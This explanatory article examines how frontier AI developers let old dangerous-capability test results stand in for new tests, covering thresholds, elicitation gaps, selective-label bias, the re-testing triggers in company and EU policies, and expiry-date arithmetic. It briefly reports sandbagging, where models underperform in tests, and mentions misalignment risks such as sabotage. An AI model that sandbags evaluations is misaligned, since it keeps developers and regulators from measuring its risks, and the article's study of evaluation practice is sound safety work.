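# Stale priors in deciding which AI risk domains to skip

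## What it means to skip a risk domain on old evidence

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, but they rarely test every area equally thoroughly. If a developer's last model scored far below the level of concern in one area, the developer may run only a quick check on the next model, or none at all, and rely on the old result. This saves time and is often reasonable, but it goes wrong when the new model can do things the old one could not, because the old result doesn't cover those abilities.

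### Domains, thresholds and tests

A risk domain is an area of possible severe harm that developers assess separately. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. Developers work from shorter lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring three domains at each release the document covers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It places five more areas, including nuclear weapons, on a research list without that commitment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026.

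Each domain has one or more thresholds, which are capability levels, defined in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Uplift is the general term for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, "Critical", needs them during development.

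Tests differ widely in the effort they take. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the least demanding method compares a new model's scores on automated question sets with those of an earlier model, and takes days. A more thorough test checks whether the model has a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. For a model near a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results look worrying. In the most demanding test, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without. The Forum doubts that developers can do this for every model.

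Developers can decide when to switch from low-effort tests to intensive ones by setting an alert threshold, a test score below the real threshold that gives them early warning. OpenAI's near equivalent is the "indicative threshold", a score at which a model may already have reached the real one. If the automated scores stay under it, the company's safety advisers may recommend no further action.

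### Why testers leave some domains alone

Testing competes with the release schedule. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep pace, as well as occasional deeper studies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

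Testers ration their effort, usually by how far a model seems to be from the threshold. The Forum reasons that if a model appears far away, a modest improvement over its predecessor need not trigger in-depth testing, because even a large measurement error would not put it close. A skip judgment is a decision to give a domain little or no new testing because the model seems far below the threshold. It rests on a prior, which is the belief testers hold about a model's capability before they test it, usually drawn from earlier models' results. Company frameworks and European rules both leave some room for such judgments.

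An invented example shows how skipping a domain on old evidence can fail. A developer tests its models in four domains, with 100 tasks in each and an alert threshold of 50 tasks solved. Its last model solved 41 in biology, 44 in persuasion, 6 in cyberattack and 4 in AI research. The testers have two weeks to test the new model. They spend both weeks on biology and persuasion, and for the other two domains they copy "far below" from the last model's file.

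The new model, however, has had reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through long chains of steps before answering. It gains only three points on a general-knowledge quiz. But breaking into a network takes a long chain of steps, and if anyone had run the tests, the model would have solved 55 of the hacking tasks and 7 of the AI research tasks. The developer releases it with "far below" written beside both domains. That is true for AI research, but for cyberattack it is a false clearance, which is a finding or assumption of "far below" for a system that is near or above the threshold.

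The warning sign was in the training plan and could not show up in a quiz score. The Forum says more generally that when a model gains a qualitatively new ability, such as extended reasoning, developers may need to assess that ability separately even if the model looks weaker on standard benchmarks. It adds that developers may decide in advance that a certain score increase or length of time will require a fuller assessment, whatever the perceived distance.

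### Stale results and under-measured results

The false clearance in the example could have arisen in two ways. The last model's score of 6 may have been accurate when it was measured, and reasoning training then changed what the system could do. In that case the skip judgment is stale, because its evidence no longer describes the system in use. Or the score may have been wrong from the start, because the testers gave the last model one attempt at each task and no tools, and with better support it would have solved 55 that same week. This second case isn't staleness in the strict sense, because the evidence never described even the old system, but the file looks the same in both cases.

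Let *s* be the old score, *A* the alert threshold, *u* the amount better testing would have added to the score at the time, and *c* the amount the system has gained since. The system now in use would score *s* + *u* + *c*, so "far below" holds only while *u* + *c* is well short of *A* − *s*. In the example, that gap is 44 tasks. A gain of 49 from either source would close it, and so would 25 from one and 24 from the other, though neither of those smaller gains would close it alone.

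The size of *u*, which can be very large, depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or fine-tuning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. A later project gave the same model a new scaffold (or harness), the software that provides a model with tools, memory and repeated attempts. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several.

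Whether the 5% was stale or under-measured depends on whether the first testers could have built the scaffold themselves. The test under-measured the model if methods available on the test date would have produced the higher score, and the result went stale if that score needed something that came later. Like many real cases, this one is hard to classify.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Success proves an ability, but failure may only show that the testers did not find the right method. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation in its own work as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could significantly raise its performance. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models underperformed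 in tests, a pattern called sandbagging. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI testing, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version. As *Frontier Lag* argues, a "far below" finding that does not record the tools and attempts behind it is really a claim about a test configuration.

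A low score is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability if testers tried hard to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart grant that, for misuse by people, testers only need to be better at eliciting the ability than the likely attackers, but they doubt that current tests meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this point because it had committed to intensive elicitation but had not justified the claim that its tests were comprehensive enough.

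The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Running the same weak test on each new model keeps the evidence current but doesn't change *u*. A single excellent test addresses *u*, but its result still goes out of date.

### What can change after a test

The system can change when the developer releases a new model, when the developer trains the existing one further, or when someone builds a new scaffold around it. The developer knows about a new model, but anyone with access may add a scaffold without the developer's knowledge. The Forum warns that better prompts or tools may bring out abilities months after launch that were out of reach at launch, and it suggests that developers treat some results as valid for only a limited time.

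Further training is easy to overlook because the product may keep its name. Post-training covers all training after the first large run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as reasoning training. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate risky updates, including further fine-tuning and access to new tools, before launching them.

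Testers don't always have to start over when a model changes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the reusable parts of an evaluation, such as task definitions and scoring procedures, from claims about what the model produces, which need new evidence once the build changes materially. By that standard, the hypothetical developer could have rerun its existing hacking test, but it relied on the old score instead.

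### Four outcomes and a missing record

A domain is either tested or skipped, and the model is either near the threshold (or above it) or far below.

| | Model near or above the threshold | Model far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | A good test raises the alert; a weak one produces a false clearance | The test confirms the distance, at some cost |
| **Skipped** | False clearance, with no new score on file | Sound skip, with no new score on file |

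When evaluators skip a risk domain, their records look the same whether the judgment was right or wrong, because only the test they didn't run could show which it was.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision selected. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can mislead when only selected patients receive the definitive test. If doctors order that test only for patients who already look ill, they learn little about the patients they wrongly sent home. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of either humans or machines on the unlabelled cases. The evidence for judging a decision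 system comes from what D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls "the very decision system we seek to improve".

Suppose a developer tests 20 domains closely over several releases, finds 8 (40%) near the threshold, and skips 20 others. It cannot assume that 40% of the skipped domains are also near the threshold, because it skipped them for appearing far from it, but it also cannot assume that none are.

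Some errors surface later, when the developer tests its next model properly, when outsiders run the missing test, or when someone misuses the system. Large errors are more likely to be discovered in these ways than small ones. A false alarm, meaning an expectation that a capability is near or present when it is not, also tends to prompt testing that can expose it, while a false clearance in a skipped domain prompts none. A simple count of known mistakes will therefore tend to make developers look more alarmist than they are.

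### What counts as proved wrong

There is no direct record, so the evidence has to come from events that contradict an earlier belief. Three kinds of event count here as proving a belief wrong, and some are stronger evidence than others.

The most consequential case is when a developer declares that a threshold has been reached in a domain where it had earlier reported "below". The developer is then applying its own definition, often against its own interests. But a declaration can be a precaution. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Similarly, during the 2026 jump in cyber capability, OpenAI first announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra, after assessing earlier models at High. OpenAI's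 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. Such a declaration shows that "far below" is no longer tenable, but it does not establish that the model has the dangerous capability. It also does not show that the earlier finding was wrong when it was made, since the model may have improved.

A large measured jump is stronger evidence about capability than about danger, because a model can improve greatly on a benchmark while real attackers still lack materials, access or skill. A jump is "large" if it closes most or all of the gap between the old score and the alert threshold. If a test has no such threshold, the jump may instead be measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The comparison is clean only if testers used the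 same tasks and comparable elicitation both times; otherwise the jump mixes *u* with *c*.

An outcome outside the range that experts thought likely is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence about skip judgments. It shows that informed people misjudged the pace of change, and a developer's testers may have shared their view, but it does not show that any developer skipped anything. Its value depends heavily on who the experts were and how precise the question was. The remark by Bengio and colleagues that capabilities are improving "faster than many experts anticipated" would not qualify by itself, because it gives no range. Forecasts with stated ranges have the advantage of being recorded before the result is known, so they can reveal capabilities that arrived late as readily as those that arrived early.

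## Rules that let an earlier model's results stand in for new tests

Large AI developers publish safety policies that set out when they must test a model for dangerous capabilities. A re-testing trigger is a condition that requires them to test again, such as a large rise in general ability or the passing of a fixed number of months. If a new model doesn't meet the condition, the developer may keep relying on an earlier model's results. The trigger therefore determines when a developer may skip new tests and how old the evidence behind that decision can be.

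Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and keeps a public log of the changes. Over those three years, the trigger for new tests changed from two numerical thresholds to a judgment by Anthropic's own staff.

### Fourfold growth or three months

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to testing its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even if the jump came in the middle of a training run. The company also had to test "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

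Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also counts improvements in method. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as much calculation as the last one, and a better method makes each unit of calculation twice as productive. Producing a model this good with the old method would have taken four times the last model's calculation, so effective compute has risen fourfold. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so in 2023 Anthropic intended to infer it from measures such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, which falls in a fairly regular way as training grows.

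The company also wanted its tests to go off before a model became dangerous, so it aimed for a safety buffer of six times effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold gap between tests. Suppose the warning test goes off at an effective compute of *W* and the real threshold is 6*W*. In the worst case, evaluators test a model just before it reaches *W*, get no warning, and test again just before it reaches 4*W*. The test then goes off, and the model's effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) before it reaches the threshold. Training can continue within that margin while the evaluators finish their work.

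Alert thresholds in other companies' policies serve the same purpose. A developer relies on a test result until the next test, so the alert threshold must be low enough to leave a buffer for whatever the model gains in between. If a model can grow by a factor *k* between tests and the buffer is *b*, the scheme works only while *k* is smaller than *b*. It also depends on someone running the test, so an alert threshold gives no warning in a domain that testers have skipped.

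The 2023 policy let testers start with a simple multiple-choice quiz and skip the harder tests unless the model did well on it. Under the policy, if evaluators later found that they had under-elicited a model already in use, and that it could pass the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among the existing ones.

### Why the interval doubled

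Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". The company said the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

Anthropic's online log (2026) gives more detail about that first year. The most recent round of tests finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, and the company wanted the longer interval "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the testers did not design their tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed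 minimal risk, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

In the earlier formula, the company accepted a larger *c* (gains after the test) in exchange for a smaller *u* (what better testing would have added). That can be a good trade. A team with 24 weeks of evaluators' time a year can run four six-week rounds or two twelve-week rounds, and if a proper test takes ten weeks, only the twelve-week rounds are long enough.

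Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in the same revision. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be, and promised informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

In a footnote to its 2024 policy, the company informally estimated that post-training improvements had multiplied effective compute by about 3 a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, they would multiply it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The 2023 scheme left a margin of 1.5 in the worst case, which would cover three months of such gains but not the longer interval of six. This calculation assumes that post-training gains come on top of a full fourfold increase from pretraining, the first large training run, and that they build up evenly. A new scaffold can bring a much larger gain all at once, as it did for GPT-4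 Turbo.

### The "notably more capable" standard

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, the company first ran a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. If a model did not meet the standard, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary".

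Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment prevents small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed, at least those that effective compute measures. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then releases four more, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If it compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of the four would trigger a full assessment. Compared with the assessed model, the third has about 3.4 times the effective compute and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth triggers one.

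Effective compute measures some kinds of progress much better than others. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, but reasoning training comes afterwards. The company had no metric for post-training gains, so it counted them in calendar time. A month of intensive reinforcement learning that greatly improves a model's ability to carry out long tasks therefore counts the same as a month of minor adjustments. Unless the automated tests detected the change or the officer intervened, the developer could rely on the old assessment for another five months.

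Averaging across skills can also hide a large gain in one of them. Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted combination of data sets in areas such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question. Suppose the combination weights four skills equally, and evaluators take the fourth root of the product of the four gains. A model with a hundredfold gain in hacking and no gain in the other three skills would show an overall gain of about 3.2-fold, which is below the trigger.

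The policy also limited its strictest commitments, the formal thresholds, to AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyber operations, Anthropic promised only continuing assessment, with specialised tests either before or after release. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the subject too poorly understood.

In the AI research domain, an easier test could stand in for a harder one. The company considered it sufficient to show that a model could not yet carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It would test for the full threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, only once a model reached this earlier checkpoint. This is sound if a model must acquire the easier ability first, but it would fail if a model became useful at research by some other route while still doing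 poorly on the software tasks.

Anthropic took some precautions against relying too long on an old result. Evaluators had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the scores before the next full round of tests. They also had to leave a safety margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after the test. If a model scored just below a threshold, the officer could shorten the interval by allowing less than a fourfold rise before stronger safeguards were in place. The company admitted that it found these effects very difficult to estimate.

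### From a number to a judgment

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every new model. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

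Between reports, a release triggers a separate analysis if Anthropic determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before. The policy doesn't give a numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

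Leaving the number out lets staff take account of reasoning training or a new scaffold that would barely register in effective compute. But the people who decide whether a model has changed enough may be the same people who believe the old result still holds, and outsiders have no figure to check their decision against. The clause on public releases also names only three areas of earlier analysis: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Misalignment here means that an AI system might carry out sabotage or pursue goals its developers did not intend. The clause does not name cyberattacks. Anthropic may still test for them, and it describes the policy as deliberately less than comprehensive, but a large improvement in hacking ability alone would not clearly oblige it to publish a new analysis under this clause.

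The reporting schedule is a partial safeguard, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a jump. Every report must give the evidence on each model it covers, including evaluations, but the policy doesn't set a maximum age for those results, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. If Anthropic begins using a sufficiently risky internal model between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has since learned. This more unusual requirement creates some of the record that is otherwise missing when developers skip a test.

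Some of Anthropic's recent statements are in tension with relying on old results. In 2024 the company was reassured by smooth improvement, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". In February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying on subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

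The company can also meet the current threshold for automated research in advance, because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company observes or expects. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models. Reviewers can disagree about such judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

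### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind ties its assessments more closely to releases. Under versions 3 and 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it carries out a full risk assessment when it first deploys a new model externally. For later versions of the same model, it assesses the risks again only if there are "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Because of the "or", a new ability can require an assessment even when general scores have barely moved. In the invented example, a developer following this rule would have had to consider whether reasoning training had given the model a meaningful new capability, even though the quiz score rose only three points. The rule offers less protection when nobody has yet seen what the training did, since developers often discover a new ability by running the test they are deciding whether to skip. It also doesn't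 cover an unchanged model for which outsiders have built a better scaffold, because it applies only to new versions.

DeepMind sets alert thresholds at test scores which suggest that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. The right gap between the alert threshold and the danger level depends on a forecast of progress. If a company expects models to gain 10 points before the next assessment, a 15-point gap is adequate, but it would be far too small if a new training method could add 40 points.

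OpenAI's trigger is its definition of a covered release. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models that it plans to release and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the state of the art, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use. It also covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the old report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. This last rule directly addresses stale judgments, even when the model itself stays the same.

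The rule is weaker for minor updates and for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The framework covers these only if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount. A developer that expects no such increase has little reason to run the test that would reveal one, so it has to learn of the increase some other way, perhaps from general benchmarks or from users.

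### The European "similarly safe or safer" clause

Company policies of this kind also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The Code deals with the reuse of old evidence more openly than most company policies do, and it lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

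The developer must compare the new model with a safe reference model. This is one whose risks the developer has no good reason to consider unacceptable, and whose design, behaviour and safeguards it knows well enough to compare. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It might therefore treat a new model as similarly safe for biological weapons but still have to meet the full set of duties for cyberattack.

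For a given risk, the clause first requires that the developer cannot foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. This condition guards against relying on outdated threat scenarios, but only if the developer thinks of the new ones. For example, if the old model could only advise a hacker and the new one can carry out an attack alone, a developer who had thought of that possibility could not use the clause.

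The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks. The Code allows for a negligible margin of error, and for minor gains that do not meaningfully raise the risk. This is the most protective part of the clause because the developer has to test the new model. In the invented example, even a simple hacking benchmark would probably have shown a large rise, and the developer could not have reused the old "far below" rating. A light benchmark can still miss an ability that appears only with good tools and many attempts, in which case both models may get similarly low scores.

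Finally, the developer must know of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk. Relevant differences include architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards, and access to things such as tools. Extensive reasoning training is a known difference, so a developer who applied this condition seriously would have to explain why it did not matter, even if benchmark scores had stayed flat.

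A developer that meets all the conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to the model for that purpose afterwards. If the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified, the developer is also excused from sending the EU's AI Office the safety report update otherwise due at least every six months. These exemptions remove the checks most likely to expose an error in the developer's own comparison.

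The Code also has a duty that works against stale judgments. Developers divide each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and must estimate when they expect to build a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Such an estimate effectively limits how long a judgment of "far below" can stand. If a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier within eight months, it can hardly defend using a year-old cyber result for its newest model. However, the duty doesn't itself require a new test on the estimated date, and its value depends on how well developers can forecast.

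### Should testing wait for a jump?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 paper that graded company policies, objects to triggers of this kind, arguing that how often a developer tests should not depend on the developer noticing a jump in capability. Developers find jumps by testing, so a rule that requires testing only after a jump depends on some other, usually weaker, way of finding it.

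The objection applies most strongly to DeepMind's rule for later versions and OpenAI's rule for minor updates. It applies less strongly to the European clause, which requires fresh benchmark scores before a developer can claim the exemption. It largely did not apply to Anthropic's old six-month rule, because the six months ran whether or not anyone had noticed anything. It partly applies to the company's current reporting schedule, because the reports arrive on fixed dates but may rely on older tests.

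Developers answer that testing everything often would make the tests worse. Anthropic said in 2023 that serious evaluations can take a long time because they are likely to require fine-tuning, and a year later it reported that its quarterly schedule had taken time away from more thorough work. The Frontier Model Forum's argument about distance supports the same conclusion, because another full study of a model that really is far below the threshold takes time that evaluators could spend on a domain where the result is in doubt.

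This is a good argument against running the most demanding tests on a rigid schedule, but a much weaker one for running no test at all in a domain, since automated tests take little effort. A developer could run a light test in every domain at every release, giving the model reasonable tools and several attempts, and save the expensive studies for models that reach an alert threshold or have had a new kind of training. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this with its preliminary assessment, but it pooled the domains into a single measure, so the average could hide a large gain in one domain.

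| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in effective compute (Anthropic, until 2026) | Broad gains from larger or better pretraining | A leap in one domain; much post-training; new scaffolds |
| Three or six months on the calendar (Anthropic, until 2026) | Gradual change that nobody has noticed | A sudden gain early in the interval, until the next test |
| "Significantly more capable" (Anthropic, 2026) | Advances that the company's staff recognise as large | Advances they overlook or play down |
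| New capability or material performance gain (Google DeepMind) | Visible improvements in a later version of a model | Abilities nobody has looked for; outsiders' scaffolds |
| Definition of a covered release (OpenAI) | New frontier models; major changes in how the company offers a model | Minor updates with gains that nobody expected |
| Higher scores, new scenarios or known differences compared with a safe reference model (EU Code) | Gains on light benchmarks; foreseeable new dangers | Abilities that need strong elicitation; unforeseen dangers |
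| Alert threshold (several developers) | A tested model that is approaching the real threshold | Untested domains; gains larger than the buffer |

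## How quickly an old result loses its value

Calendar triggers, such as Anthropic's old three-month and six-month intervals, set the same wait for every domain, no matter how far the last model was from the threshold. It would make more sense to wait longer when a model is far from the threshold and less when it is close or improving fast. If capability grows at a steady rate, a short calculation gives the date when a "far below" finding expires.

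### The time left

Time horizon suits this calculation because it tends to grow by doubling. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task that AI systems complete 80% of the time doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025. Let *h* be the time horizon of the tested model, *H* the horizon at the threshold and *d* the doubling time in months. The gap is log₂(*H*/*h*) doublings, so:

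time left = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Suppose a model can manage hacking tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and the threshold is 8 hours, which is five doublings away. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has at different times given doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The model's successors would reach the threshold in 40 months at the slower rate and 23.5 months at the faster one. A developer who planned on the slower rate when the faster one was correct would expect the threshold to be reached 16.5 months later than it was.

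Progress may also come in sudden jumps. If the next release adds three doublings at once, the horizon goes from 15 minutes to 2 hours, and only two doublings remain. At 4.7 months each, that leaves 9.4 months, over 14 months less than the developer thought it had.

If the horizon *h* is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time. Confusing horizons measured at different success rates moves it further. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems of 2025 completed 2.5-hour software tasks half the time, but could complete only 20-to-30-minute tasks 80% of the time. That roughly sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, which moves the date by about a year at 4.7 months per doubling. An attacker who can try several times may not need 80% reliability, so a horizon measured at 80% can make a dangerous model look further away than it is.

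The doubling time is the least reliable input. The seven-month figure comes from about 170 research and software tasks, which leave out difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information. Bengio and colleagues say that projections for other fields are scarce, so a developer who applies a software doubling time to biology or persuasion is mostly guessing.

### Setting an expiry date

The formula gives the date on which a model should reach the threshold. A skip judgment has to expire earlier, because that date is too late to start testing again. One way to set the expiry date is to reserve some doublings as a safety margin, with *j* for a sudden jump at the next release and *e* for what better elicitation would have added to the old result. The developer also needs *L* months to run the new test and prepare safeguards.

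expiry = *d* × (log₂(*H*/*h*) − *j* − *e*) − *L*

The example starts with five doublings. If the developer sets aside three for a jump and one for weak elicitation, one remains, which takes 4.7 months at the faster rate. Preparation takes two of those months, so the judgment expires 2.7 months after the test. The same result seemed valid for 40 months when the developer assumed slow, even progress and perfect testing.

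The rule still allows long gaps for models far below the threshold. A model with a one-minute horizon is 8.9 doublings below an 8-hour threshold, so with the same margins its result would last about 21 months. A model with a 30-minute horizon is only four doublings below it, and the margins use up all four, so the developer cannot skip the domain.

The size of *j* is a judgment call. A developer could start with the largest jump it has seen between consecutive releases in any domain it tested, though the next jump may be bigger. It should therefore cancel the decision to skip a domain at once, whatever the date, if it adopts a new kind of training or learns of a much better scaffold. For *d*, the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports is safer, since a longer one may describe a period that has already ended.

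### What a score of zero shows

The formula fails if the old model solved nothing, because there is no horizon to enter. Entering zero makes the time left infinite. A row of zeros gives very little information about how far the model was from a dangerous level of capability, even though it may look like the safest reason to skip a domain.

If a model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at the usual 95% confidence level. For more than a few dozen attempts, this limit is very close to 3/*n*. If all 100 of 100 attempts fail, the success rate is probably below about 3%. If only 20 attempts are made and all fail, the limit is about 14%.

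A result of zero sets no lower limit on the true rate. The rate could be 2% or one in a million, and the test would probably still give zero. At 2%, a modest improvement could make the model dangerous, but at one in a million that may be years away. Even 3% may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit also applies only to the tasks and scaffold tested, and repeated attempts are often not independent, since a model may fail every time for the same reason.

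Very low success rates can still rise in a regular way. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small language models attempt each problem until they solved it, up to about 100,000 times. Success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test, climbed steadily with model size. The researchers used the smaller models to predict the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to within 0.05% before they trained it. Some other tasks improved faster than the usual curve, so not every trend was easy to extend, even with measurement this fine.

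Their method suits short problems that a computer can mark. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 100,000 by the 3/*n* rule, evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, which is impractical for a hacking task that runs for hours and impossible for a trial with human volunteers. For long tasks, they can more easily record how many steps the model completed before it failed.

### Steady progress that looks like a jump

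Many dangerous tasks are long chains of steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each of 32 steps right with probability *p*, independently, it completes the task with probability *p*³².

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps | Chance that 20 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 90% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 1% |
| 98% | 52% | Almost none |

A developer who counts only completed tasks sees almost no improvement as a model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%. In a test with 20 attempts, the 90% model still has an even chance of completing none. At 98% per step, it succeeds in half of all attempts. The developer's records can therefore show a sudden jump even though the model's skill has grown steadily.

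The steps in a real task are not independent. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the table's figures, and one whose early errors lead to more errors may do worse. The general pattern still helps explain why the number of completed tasks can be a poor guide to how much a model still needs to improve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about whether sudden gains in language models mostly result from this kind of arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' trend. The paper collects many examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi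 and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites three-digit addition as a striking case. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

One example in Wei and colleagues closely resembles a stale judgment to skip a risk domain, although the ability is harmless. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its basic design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, once Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The GPT-3 team's technical explanation was sensible, but it would have been a bad reason to stop testing larger models.

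Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring usually creates the jump. The table above uses a version of their calculation, which they applied to the digits of an answer. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden rise became a smooth one. When they kept the original marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

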